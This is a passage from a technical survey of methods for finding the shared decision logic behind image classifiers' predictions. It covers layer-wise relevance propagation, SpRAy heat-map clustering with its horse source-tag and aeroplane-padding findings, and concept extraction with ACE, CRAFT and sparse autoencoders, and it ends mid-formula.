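Breed is a demanding test for Lam and colleagues' method, since a network can separate cats from dogs without distinguishing a beagle from a boxer. But Chang and colleagues' explanation of the result follows from the objective. The method maximises the number of images a region covers and penalises only covered images with a different prediction, so it doesn't reward similarity within the group. If one hyperplane separates nearly all the dogs from the cats, the region that scores best will cover nearly the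 whole class.

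## The shared thing is a pattern in the heat maps

A decision region that covers nearly every dog leaves out any differences in how the network recognises them. Lapuschkin and colleagues instead explain each image separately. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), computes a heat map for each image and sorts the maps into clusters. The images in a cluster form the group, and the pattern that recurs in their maps is the common decision logic, which Lapuschkin and colleagues call a prediction strategy. The method assumes that when a network labels two images for the same reason, their heat maps will look alike.

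### Layer-wise relevance propagation

SpRAy's heat maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. Whereas Grad-CAM relies on gradients, LRP divides up the class score itself. Each pixel $p$ receives an amount of relevance $R_p$, and the amounts should add up to the class score $f(x)$:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

LRP starts with the score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Suppose unit $j$ has received relevance $R_j$. Each unit $i$ in the layer below contributed some amount $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$, typically its activation times the connecting weight. Unit $i$ gets back a share of $R_j$ in proportion to that contribution, and adds up its shares from all the units it feeds:

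$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j.$$

The shares of each $R_j$ add up to one, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. This is the conservation rule.

For example, suppose a network has two input pixels, A with value 2 and B with value 1, and two hidden units. The class score is the first unit's activation plus half the second's.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
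| Contribution from pixel A | 2 | 1 | |
| Contribution from pixel B | 2 | 3 | |
| Activation | 4 | 4 | |
| Relevance (its part of the class score) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Relevance passed to pixel A | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Relevance passed to pixel B | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The two pixels receive 2.5 and 3.5, which add up to the class score of 6.

Real networks complicate this in two ways. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) points out that conservation is exact only if the units add no constants. If unit 1 added a constant of 1, the class score would be 7, but the pixels would still receive only 6, because the constant would absorb the rest. Contributions can also cancel. If two units contribute 5 and −4.9, the sum is 0.1 and their shares are 50 and −49 times the relevance. For their neural network, Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore use a variant that shares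 out positive and negative contributions separately. In this example, the two units would receive 2 and −1 times the relevance, so the total would be unchanged. Different variants produce different heat maps from the same network, so the choice of variant can affect the clusters.

LRP is fast enough to explain every image in a large collection. On a VGG-16 network, Samek and colleagues produced 204 explanations per second with LRP, but only 2.4 per second by covering patches of the image one at a time. At those speeds, explaining a million images takes less than an hour and a half with LRP and nearly five days with the patch method.

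### From heat maps to clusters

Lapuschkin and colleagues ran SpRAy on one class at a time, using the dataset's class labels. A user with unlabelled images could use the network's predictions instead.

They first shrink each heat map to a 20-by-20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell. This speeds up the analysis and makes it more robust. Grids of 5-by-5, 10-by-10 and 50-by-50 gave similar results.

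Next they build a graph in which each heat map is a point. They join two maps if either is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours, with $k$ set to the logarithm of the number of maps. Let $W$ be the table with a 1 for each joined pair and a 0 for every other pair, and let $D$ be the diagonal table that lists how many neighbours each map has. The graph Laplacian is

$$L = D - W.$$

Its eigenvalues show how many clusters the graph contains. To see why, give each map $i$ a number $v_i$. Then

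$$v^\top L v = \sum_{\text{joined pairs}} (v_i - v_j)^2,$$

which is zero only when joined maps always have the same number. If the graph is in one piece, all the maps must then have the same number. If it is in two pieces, each piece can have its own. The number of zero eigenvalues is therefore the number of separate pieces.

Suppose six heat maps form two unconnected triangles, with each map linked to the other two in its triangle. The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding one link between the triangles changes them to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The graph is now connected, but the second eigenvalue is still small, and the large jump after it, called the eigengap, indicates two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.44 also shows which maps belong together, because it has one sign on the first triangle and the opposite sign on the second. In practice, an ordinary clustering algorithm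 uses the eigenvectors to assign maps to clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues use a normalised form of $L$, which lets them compare classes of different sizes.

The number of groups therefore comes from the data, whereas Lam and colleagues' method enlarges a region until it would include too many differently labelled images. But the gap between eigenvalues is not always visible. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with points drawn from four bell-shaped distributions. The gap after the fourth eigenvalue is clear when the distributions overlap slightly and disappears when they overlap a lot.

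### Horses and source tags

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers of the PASCAL VOC photographs, which have 20 classes. SpRAy's best-known result concerns the Fisher vector classifier, which is not a neural network. It computed descriptors of small patches, summarised them over eight areas of the picture as lists of numbers called Fisher vectors, and applied a linear classifier to those lists. The other classifier was a convolutional network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC. The two did about equally well on horses, with average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network.

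For the Fisher vector classifier, there were gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues, and Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies for "horse". In one cluster, the relevance fell on a horse and rider. In another, it fell on hurdles and other parts of a riding competition. In the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures, it fell on a source tag, a line of text naming the website the picture came from. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, and users of this popular benchmark had overlooked the tags for years.

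Lapuschkin and colleagues checked this by editing images. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". These tests don't depend on the heat maps, so they are strong evidence that the tag affected the classifier's predictions.

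They are weaker evidence that SpRAy can discover something new, because the researchers already knew about the tag from looking at individual heat maps. SpRAy added the set of images for which the classifier relied on the tag. Clustering the photographs themselves did not find this set, but gave one large group arranged by the layout and colours of the scene.

Grouping explanations can reveal differences between classifiers that comparing success rates would miss. Both classifiers appeared to do better on horse pictures with hurdles, but the heat maps suggested that only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the hurdles. The neural network's maps marked the horse, photographed from the front in mid-jump, and the rider's knees.

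### Aeroplanes and padding

Using SpRAy, Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered that the neural network was treating smooth padding as evidence of an aeroplane, which they had missed when inspecting heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square inputs, so they had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edges, which usually show plain sky in aeroplane photographs. For "aeroplane", the eigenvalues had unusually large gaps, and one small cluster of heat maps had strong relevance along the top and bottom borders.

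The finding was tested by making the images square in other ways. Mirroring the picture, cropping it, or padding it with a random colour, random noise or sky blue all lowered the average aeroplane score. Noise lowered it most and sky blue least, as expected if a smooth, sky-coloured border raises the score. Padding pictures of other objects with a suitable plain colour tended to raise their aeroplane scores, especially when the padding was at the top and bottom. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, so a strategy in this sense can be a feature that contributes to a prediction without deciding it.

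For most classes, SpRAy found no clear division. The eigenvalues suggested a single connected cloud of heat maps for both the Fisher vector classifier and the network, including for the network's horse pictures. The network's boat maps varied, with relevance on hulls and on sails, but they did not form well-separated groups, so SpRAy did not distinguish ships recognised by their sails from those recognised by their bows. Either the network combines these features in varying proportions, or the clustering can't separate them.

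### Ranking the classes of ImageNet

Reading the eigenvalues by eye is practical for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to rank classes automatically. They cluster each class's heat maps in several ways and compute a separability score $R(C)$ for each clustering $C$. The score is high when the clusters are compact and far apart. The class's overall score is the average over the set $\mathbb{K}$ of clusterings:

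$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C).$$

A person then inspects the classes with the highest scores first.

Applying this to a VGG-16 network turned up many oddities. Some pictures of garbage trucks formed a cluster because of a watermark. In the class "stole", a kind of shawl, the heat maps in one cluster showed strong relevance on the heads of shop mannequins. The class "carton" had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the middle and one in the bottom right corner. A cluster of laptops consisted of nearly identical computer-generated pictures with different designs on the lid.

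Anders and colleagues checked the ranking against their own judgement of which classes contained suspicious features. They looked at the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, the score predicted well which classes had such features. In the other two sets it did little better than chance. Some of the lowest-scoring classes also contained suspicious features, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a class is free of shortcuts.

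A test with planted shortcuts led to a similar conclusion. For each of the ten handwritten digits, Anders and colleagues trained a network on data in which a fifth of that digit's images had a distinctive colour. They then coloured all the test images to see how far the network relied on the colour. SpRAy clearly separated coloured from white images for six of the ten digits. For 8, the separability score was close to zero, even though the network often mistook coloured images of other digits for an 8. The score for 1 was high, although the colour caused comparatively little confusion.

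They also pasted some of the features found in ImageNet onto all the test images for 100 classes. A pattern of jigsaw pieces caused accuracy to collapse. The garbage truck watermark had only a slight effect, which surprised them because the heat maps had marked it strongly. The watermark may add to the evidence from a truck but be too weak to outweigh the evidence from another object. Heat maps alone can't show how much a feature affects the prediction when the rest of the picture changes.

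### Position and content

SpRAy compares heat maps cell by cell, so it may group images by where the relevant feature is instead of what it is. If two maps each have the same amount of relevance, all in a single cell, the Euclidean distance between them is the same whether those cells are adjacent or in opposite corners. Two boats recognised by their sails would have different heat maps if one sail was on the left of the picture and the other on the right, while a sail and a bow in the same place could produce similar maps.

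The published results fit this concern. The source tag produced two clusters instead of one, presumably because resizing upright and wide pictures to the same shape changed the tag's shape and position. Many of the other features found, including padding and watermarks, also stay in roughly the same place.

One solution is to stop LRP at an inner layer and cluster the relevance there. Different channels tend to respond to different content, so the method can separate features that occupy the same pixels. Delzer and Bender's example is a background texture and a colour cast, which are hard to tell apart in ordinary heat maps.

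Anders and colleagues compared layers for three ImageNet classes. The pictures of laptops and mountain bikes separated best at the input, and the most distinctive mountain bike cluster had a grey border and a watermark. The pictures of swimming trunks separated best at an inner layer, where one cluster showed men's bare upper bodies, which vary in position and pose. This suggests that simple features in fixed places show up in early layers and complex ones in later layers, but the evidence covers only three classes.

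Inner layers still keep some information about position. According to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), Anders and colleagues cluster the whole grid of relevance for every channel. Summing each channel's relevance over all positions would remove that information, but the result would be a record of which internal units mattered, not a heat map.

Another solution is to align the images. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) warps the heat maps of brain scans to a standard brain template before applying SpRAy, so each cell covers roughly the same part of the brain in every patient. This works because brains have a similar layout, which is not true of photographs of ships.

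### What a person still has to do

SpRAy returns clusters of images and heat maps, which a person then has to interpret. In the swimming trunks class, the two most distinctive of 32 clusters showed good examples of swimming trunks, and the cluster showing the men's upper bodies ranked third. Anders and colleagues conclude that a person must make the final decision, and *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* likewise leaves people to judge whether an unusual cluster is a valid strategy or a shortcut.

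This seems acceptable for judging whether a feature is legitimate, because legitimacy depends on the classifier's purpose as well as its computations. Looking through a few dozen clusters is also far less work than looking through thousands of heat maps. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy for this reason to label which images contained a shortcut. SpRAy struggled with complex features and very small groups, but the only broadly suitable alternative they knew of was labelling by hand.

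Stating the logic itself is harder. A heat map marks a place, and several properties of that place could explain the prediction. The aeroplane clusters showed that the borders mattered, but only the padding experiments established that the network responded to smooth, sky-coloured borders.

### Errors in the heat maps

Clustering may make a systematic fault in the heat maps look more convincing. If the Grad-CAM mistake that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found recurred in the same way over hundreds of images, the maps would form a neat cluster and look like a strategy. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) cites work showing that explanations from LRP-type methods can, under some conditions, stop being specific to the task. Clusters of such maps would probably reflect the images more than the network's reasons. Anders and colleagues mention that people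 can alter a model so that its heat maps show almost anything while its predictions stay the same.

Samek and colleagues point out that nobody has a set of correct heat maps to compare against, because making one would require knowing how the network decides. They found that removing the pixels LRP ranked highest lowered the class score much faster than removing pixels at random, for both VGG-16 and another standard network, ResNet-50, so LRP's maps contain real information about what the networks use. SpRAy also works with other kinds of heat map, so a user can check whether a cluster still appears with a different one. This check is useful, but two methods could share the same fault.

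A more convincing approach is to change the images and see whether the predictions change, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, combined heat maps with this kind of test. They trained networks to distinguish 990 brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from 990 scans of healthy people. Accuracy was 71.1% on the full scans and 81.6% after skull-stripping, a standard step that removes everything outside the brain. They then converted the stripped scans to pure black and white, removing most of the texture inside the brain, and trained new networks on them. At the highest of three brightness thresholds, accuracy was still 81.6%.

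The heat maps for the stripped scans highlighted the outline of the brain, and Tinauer and colleagues concluded that the networks relied on contours introduced by the stripping. They also clustered the heat maps, but the retraining is the stronger evidence. It shows that the networks could classify the scans without the texture, and this result doesn't depend on the heat maps being accurate.

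## The shared thing is a set of extracted concepts

Concept extraction tries to identify the visual property behind a prediction, which a heat map doesn't show. A *concept* here is a direction or cluster in the network's activations (the numbers its layers output) that researchers treat as one visual property, such as stripes, fur or a police logo. An algorithm finds these concepts and measures how much each contributes to a prediction. On this account, the images in a group share the concepts that produced their label.

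Earlier methods needed a person to supply labelled examples of every concept. The methods below don't, but a person still has to look at each concept and decide what it is.

### ACE: clustering pieces of images

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which Lam and colleagues later used as a baseline. ACE works on one class at a time. It first cuts each image into segments, patches of similar colour and texture, at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 segments per image). Small segments tend to capture textures, and large ones tend to capture parts or whole objects. ACE then resizes every segment to the network's input size, fills the space around it with grey and runs it through the network.

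Next, k-means clustering sorts the segments into 25 clusters by their activations at a late layer. With 50 images, a class yields 7,250 segments. ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest each cluster's centre and drops clusters that come from very few images. For example, one photograph of a police van on a lawn can produce many similar grass segments that have nothing to do with police vans in general.

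Finally, ACE gives each remaining cluster a TCAV score, which is the share of the class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly in the direction of the concept. A score of 0.9 means that the class score would rise for 90% of the images.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in the Inception-V3 network. For police vans, the lettering on the van was important and the asphalt was not. For basketball, the players' jerseys were the most important concept, ahead of the ball. This is because of the training data, where 48 of the 50 basketball images they inspected contained a jersey.

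People found the clusters coherent. When 30 participants picked the odd one out of six images, they were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. When asked to describe a concept in one word, 56% of participants on average gave the most common word or a synonym.

The concepts also affected the network's predictions. Removing the five most important ones from test images made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. Ghorbani and colleagues then pasted segments of each class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network labelled more than 80% of these collages correctly, and scattered pieces of jersey could be enough for it to predict "basketball".

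ACE describes a class but does not divide its images into groups. It can also split what looks like one concept. For example, wavy, calm and shiny sea formed three clusters with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network treats these surfaces differently. Because k-means puts each segment in exactly one cluster, ACE can't assign a segment that shows both a sail and the sea behind it to both concepts.

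### Factorising the activations

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) allows one piece of an image to contain several concepts. It starts with all the images that the network assigns to a class, whatever their correct label, to help explain the network's mistakes too. This also lets it work with unlabelled images. It takes random crops of these images instead of grey-padded segments, because modern networks see many crops during training and grey padding can distort the result.

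Each crop goes through the network up to a late layer, and each channel is then averaged over all positions. The result is one list of numbers per crop. Stacking the lists as rows gives a table $A$, which CRAFT approximates as the product of two smaller tables:

$$A \approx UW, \qquad \text{minimising } \tfrac{1}{2}\|A-UW\|^2 \text{ with } U\ge 0,\ W\ge 0.$$

Each row of $W$ is a concept, written as a pattern of activity across the channels. Each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept one crop contains. This method is called non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Because no entry can be negative, concepts cannot cancel one another out, which tends to produce recognisable parts. For a new image, the algorithm keeps $W$ fixed and solves for the image's row of $U$.

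For example, suppose a layer has four channels and $W$ contains three concepts: sail $(2,1,0,0)$, bow $(0,1,2,0)$ and water $(0,0,1,1)$. Four pictures of ships might then break down as follows.

| Image | Sail | Bow | Water | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sail, plain background | 2 | 0 | 0 | (4, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2: sail, open sea | 2 | 0 | 5 | (4, 2, 5, 5) |
| 3: bow, plain background | 0 | 2 | 0 | (0, 2, 4, 0) |
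| 4: bow, open sea | 0 | 2 | 5 | (0, 2, 9, 5) |

The second row is twice the sail pattern plus five times the water pattern, but k-means would have to assign image 2 to a single concept.

Averaging over positions also avoids SpRAy's difficulty with location, because a sail gives the same row of $U$ wherever it is. To recover the location, CRAFT traces each concept's coefficient back to the pixels and draws a heat map for each concept. In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear when shovelling snow.

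Some concepts are hard to interpret because late layers blend several properties together. For such a concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeats the factorisation on their activations at an earlier layer, which gives sub-concepts. Fel and colleagues tested these sub-concepts with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people. When shown a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, about three quarters of each group thought it fitted the sub-concept better.

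A more demanding test measured whether explanations help people work out a rule that applies to new images. Participants saw images with the network's predictions and explanations, then predicted what the network would do with images they hadn't seen. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who saw no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations improved accuracy.

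| Task | CRAFT | Best heat-map method | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, with a biased classifier | 1.53 | 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Red foxes and kit foxes | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

CRAFT's concepts clearly helped people spot the biased classifier's rule. On the leaf task, they helped only very slightly more than the best heat maps. On the fox task, which was chosen for its complicated errors, people did worse with the concepts than with no explanation.

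### Choosing a factorisation

In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) point out that ACE and CRAFT solve the same problem, $A\approx UW$, under different constraints. In ACE, each row of $U$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Principal component analysis (PCA) is another option. It requires the concepts to be perpendicular to one another but allows negative numbers.

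They compared the three on ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. These are the results for ResNet-50. Instability measures how much the concepts change when the method runs on different subsets of the images.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Sparsity (higher means fewer concepts per image) | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, as in ACE | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF, as in CRAFT | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
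| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

PCA reproduces the activations best, but it uses every concept for every image, and its concepts change a lot with the data. It is also especially unsuitable here because it looks for directions in which the images differ, so it can miss a property they all share, such as the dog's head in pictures of dogs. Fel and colleagues choose NMF as a compromise.

### From concepts to groups of images

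A concept's coefficient shows how much of it an image contains, and its importance shows how much it contributes to the prediction. Suppose the last layer of the toy network computes the ship score by multiplying the four channels by $(1,1,1,-1)$ and adding up. One unit of sail then adds $2+1=3$ to the score and one unit of bow adds $1+2=3$, but one unit of water adds $1-1=0$. In general, if $w_i$ is the pattern of concept $i$, $u_i$ its coefficient and $c$ the list of class weights, the concept's importance is

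$$\varphi_i = u_i\,(w_i\cdot c).$$

All four ship images get a score of 6. Images 1 and 2 have the importance vector $(6,0,0)$, so their score comes entirely from the sail. Images 3 and 4 have $(0,6,0)$, so their score comes entirely from the bow. Grouping by activations would pair the images differently, because image 1 is 7.1 away from image 2 but only 5.7 away from image 3. Grouping by importance puts images 1 and 2 together even though one is full of sea and the other isn't.

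Fel and colleagues use this idea to draw a *strategic cluster graph*. They compute an importance vector for each image in a class and lay the images out on a plane with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points close together. The colour of each point shows its most important concept. Images close together have similar importance vectors, so the network reached its predictions for them in a similar way, whether or not they look alike. The graph for "espresso" has groups for foam, latte art, transparent cups, cup handles and the coffee in the cup.

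Each concept has a *prevalence*, the share of images in which it is the most important concept, and a *reliability*, the network's accuracy on those images.

For "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the images. The other concepts were a wedge shape, green objects hanging on a tree, and a pile of round yellow objects. When the pile was the most important concept, the network was right only 40% of the time. The graph also helps explain false positives. The network labelled an orange "lemon" because of its peel texture, and a cathedral roof "lemon" because part of it was shaped like a wedge.

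This comes close to the task's goal, since it gives a set of images, a visual property that accounts for their label, and a count. It also avoids the circular problem, because the algorithm learns the concepts from the whole class before forming the groups.

Computing reliability requires correct labels, so someone with only unlabelled images can compute only prevalence. Colouring each image by its top concept also hides mixtures. A lemon image in which the peel contributes slightly more than the wedge shape counts as a peel image, just like one in which only the peel matters. The 90% figure loses this distinction, which is still present in the full importance vectors.

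### Sparse autoencoders

Most recent work extracts concepts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to compress and rebuild the activations of another network. Given a list of activations $x$, it computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\top (x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}^\top z + b.$$

$z$ contains the concept coefficients, $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version of $x$, and $\sigma$ is a function such as the ReLU. Training adjusts the weights so that $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ while most entries of $z$ are zero. A popular version, TopK, enforces this sparsity by keeping only the $K$ largest entries of $z$. The rows of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the concepts, and together they form the dictionary.

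This is again a factorisation $A\approx UW$, with $z$ as a row of $U$, but the dictionary usually contains more concepts than the layer has channels. The extra concepts are useful because single channels often respond to several unrelated things, which suggests that networks represent more properties in a layer than it has channels. Once trained, the autoencoder also finds a new image's coefficients in a single pass, without solving a separate problem.

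Autoencoders can break one visual concept into pieces. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the training objective, which treats each patch of an image separately. Shuffling the patches would not change the objective's value, so it doesn't favour one concept that covers a whole lawn over several that each cover scattered bits of it. This could affect grouping, because two photographs of the same kind of sail might end up with different concepts.

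Mencattini and colleagues' Spatial-SAE splits each patch's coefficients into a smooth part, estimated from the neighbouring patches, and a remainder for local detail. Training penalises differences between the smooth parts of neighbouring patches, using the same graph Laplacian that SpRAy uses to compare heat maps. They tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with known concepts, in 300 settings per type. The spatial version recovered the concepts better in 96% of comparisons on average.

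They then used DINOv2, a vision transformer, on images in which people had marked the objects and regions. With TopK, the match between concepts and annotations rose from 57.5 to 65.4, where 100 is the score of a classifier trained on the labels. The spatial version rebuilt the activations less accurately, mainly in fine detail. That may be acceptable for recognising lawns and ceilings, but it could be a problem for someone looking for a small watermark.

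### Explaining why an image belongs with a group

Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, use autoencoder concepts to explain why a network represents two images similarly. Let $f(a,b)$ be the similarity of activations $a$ and $b$, and let $a^{-k}$ be $a$ with concept $k$ removed. The importance of concept $k$ is the total drop in similarity when it is removed from each image in turn:

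$$e_k(a,b) = \big[f(a,b)-f(a^{-k},b)\big] + \big[f(a,b)-f(a,b^{-k})\big].$$

Averaging over all pairs of images in a group shows what the images have in common, while averaging only over pairs that include one chosen image shows how that image relates to the group.

Roberts and colleagues tested how well a simple linear model could predict the similarity of two images from their explanation. Across six networks, including the convolutional ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, the explanations accounted for 94% of the variation in cosine similarity, compared with 73% for explanations made by blurring parts of the images.

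They also tried the method on photographs of clothes, using the DINOv3 transformer and no labels. Starting from a striped long-sleeved shirt, they found a cluster of similar images and explained the cluster in terms of the neckline, the stripes and the contrast with the background. A random sample from that cluster contained striped T-shirts.

But a concept can make two images similar without contributing to their predictions, as the toy example shows. Images 2 and 4, the sail and the bow at sea, have a similarity of 74 when measured by the dot product. Removing water from one image reduces the similarity by 70, and removing it from the other reduces it by 50, so water has an importance of 120. Bow has 24 and sail has 4. The total is 148, twice the similarity. Roberts and colleagues prove that this always holds for the dot product when the concepts reproduce the activations exactly. Water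 accounts for most of the similarity between the two images, but it contributes nothing to either ship score.

### Concepts that are present but not used

The same problem affects any method that stops after extracting concepts. Factorisation finds patterns that help to rebuild the activations, whether or not the last layers use them. In an example from Fel, Boutin and colleagues, the concept of grass may be needed to describe the activations for pictures of St Bernards but be irrelevant to the label.

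Importance scores are the standard reply, and their quality varies. ACE's TCAV score relies on gradients, which can be noisy, especially far from the output. CRAFT instead multiplies every concept's coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, many times over, and records how the class score $Y$ varies. If $M_i$ is the random number for concept $i$ and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the others, the concept's importance is its total Sobol index:

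$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the variation in the class score that would remain, on average, if all the other concepts stayed fixed. If two concepts contribute 3 and 1 to a score and don't interact, their indices are 0.9 and 0.1. *CRAFT* reports that, in tests on more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices reduced the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores.

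The calculation is simplest when the concepts come from the layer just before the class scores. There the contributions add up, as in the toy network, so removing the largest first must lower the class score fastest. Fel and colleagues prove that four existing ways of measuring importance, including the one they use for their graphs, give the best possible removal order in this case.

So the reply works only for the concepts that the algorithm has found. The importance scores describe how the network responds to $UW$, not to the original activations $A$. NMF has a relative error of 0.57 on ResNet-50, so the two can differ considerably. A shortcut that affects only a few images could be in the part of $A$ that $UW$ fails to reproduce, where no importance score would reveal it.

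### The number of concepts

The analyst decides how many concepts to extract. ACE began with 25 clusters for every class, but Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that its settings should probably vary by class, since a natural scene may contain fewer concepts than a city street. The number of concepts affects the groups. Two concepts couldn't reproduce the four toy images exactly, so sail, bow and water would have to share those two, and the division between sails and bows might disappear. With too many concepts, the sails could split into white sails and striped sails that the network treats alike.

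CRAFT's recursive step makes the first choice less important, because the analyst can split a concept later. But the analyst still has to decide when a concept is clear enough, and their idea of clarity may not match the distinctions the network makes.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, looked for a better way to make this choice. They trained four types of autoencoder on the outputs of two transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 concepts. They matched the concepts to human annotations of birds' features and of objects in everyday scenes. Up to three concepts could be combined to match one annotation, so "striped belly" could match a concept for stripes together with one for belly.

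A match may occur only because two things tend to appear together, so they also made pairs of images that differed in one respect. For example, an image-editing model changed a bird's breast from plain to spotted, or removed an umbrella from a street. If a concept represents spots, it should switch on when the spots appear.

Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded worse to the edits. For TopK autoencoders trained on the bird images with CLIP, the match improved up to 2,048 concepts, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend medium-sized dictionaries. They also found that some established interpretability measures barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, and one measure scored the untrained version higher.

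This lets analysts use evidence to choose a size, but only where annotations exist. It also does not count unannotated concepts, such as a hospital's marker.

### Different runs, different concepts

Training the same autoencoder twice on the same data, with different random starting values, can produce very different concepts. If the groups depend on the concepts, the groups may change too.

Part of the difficulty is that NMF can factor the same activations in more than one way. Suppose two images have the activations $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$. NMF can describe them exactly as mixtures of the concepts $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, or as pure examples of the concepts $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$. The images share both concepts in the first description and none in the second.

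More data doesn't always help identify the concepts. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat concepts as hidden causes of the activations and show that different causes can generate exactly the same activations. In their example, a feature takes the values $u$ and $v$ equally often. One explanation has a concept for each value. Another has a concept $a$, present three quarters of the time, that produces $u$ in two thirds of cases and $v$ in the rest, and a concept $b$, present the rest of the time, that always produces $v$. Both predict $u$ half the time. But when $v$ occurs, the concept is certain under the first explanation, while $a$ and $b$ are equally likely under the second.

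The analyst therefore needs assumptions to settle the matter, for instance that few concepts are present at once or that they combine in a particular way. Squires and Ravikumar give a general test of whether a set of assumptions is strong enough to make the concepts unique. They identify the changes to the concepts that are compatible with the assumptions about both how concepts are distributed and how concepts produce activations. If these changes only rename the concepts, the concepts are unique. Their theory covers several existing methods and lets an analyst investigate instability by examining each method's assumptions.

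A more practical response is to restrict the dictionary. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) keeps each concept close to a weighted average of real activations, which limits how much the dictionary can change between runs. The idea comes from archetypal analysis, an older statistical method that builds its reference points from real observations in the same way. For pictures of rabbits, the archetypal version found separate concepts for ears, face, body and paws, which were more detailed than those of an ordinary TopK autoencoder. However, Mencattini and colleagues point out that it still treats patches as independent.

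Simpler methods are also more stable, as the low figures for k-means and NMF on ResNet-50 show. Some choices make little difference. For example, *FastCAV* (2025) replaced ACE's method of computing concept directions with a faster one and got similar explanations.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that some of the instability may be harmless. Many properties vary continuously, and networks can represent them along curves or surfaces instead of single directions. An autoencoder may cover such a curve with many concepts, each for a short stretch. One run might produce concepts for red, yellow and blue, and another for orange, green and violet, but both would describe the same range of colours. Bhalla and colleagues therefore propose grouping concepts by which ones tend to occur together or exclude each other, instead of interpreting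 each concept separately.

This reply is useful for learning which properties a network represents, but less useful for deciding which images form a group. In the colour example, an orange-red fish would be in the red group after one run and the orange group after the other, and the group sizes would change too. Grouping images by whole sets of concepts might avoid this. But much of Bhalla and colleagues' evidence comes from a language model and artificial data, so it is unclear how much of the instability in image classifiers has this harmless cause.

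## The shared thing is a pattern of use of internal units

A trained network's channels stay the same, whereas a learned dictionary of concepts can change from one run to the next. One can therefore compare predictions by how much each channel contributed to them, without first learning a dictionary. On this account, images share a logic when the same channels contribute to their predictions in similar proportions. Adding up a channel's contribution over the whole image also removes information about where in the image it came from.

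### Relevance through chosen channels

The contributions can come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which gives every channel some relevance on the way from the class score back to the pixels. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, use this to explain what individual channels do. Their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), sends relevance back through chosen channels only:

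$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\; m_j\, R_j,$$

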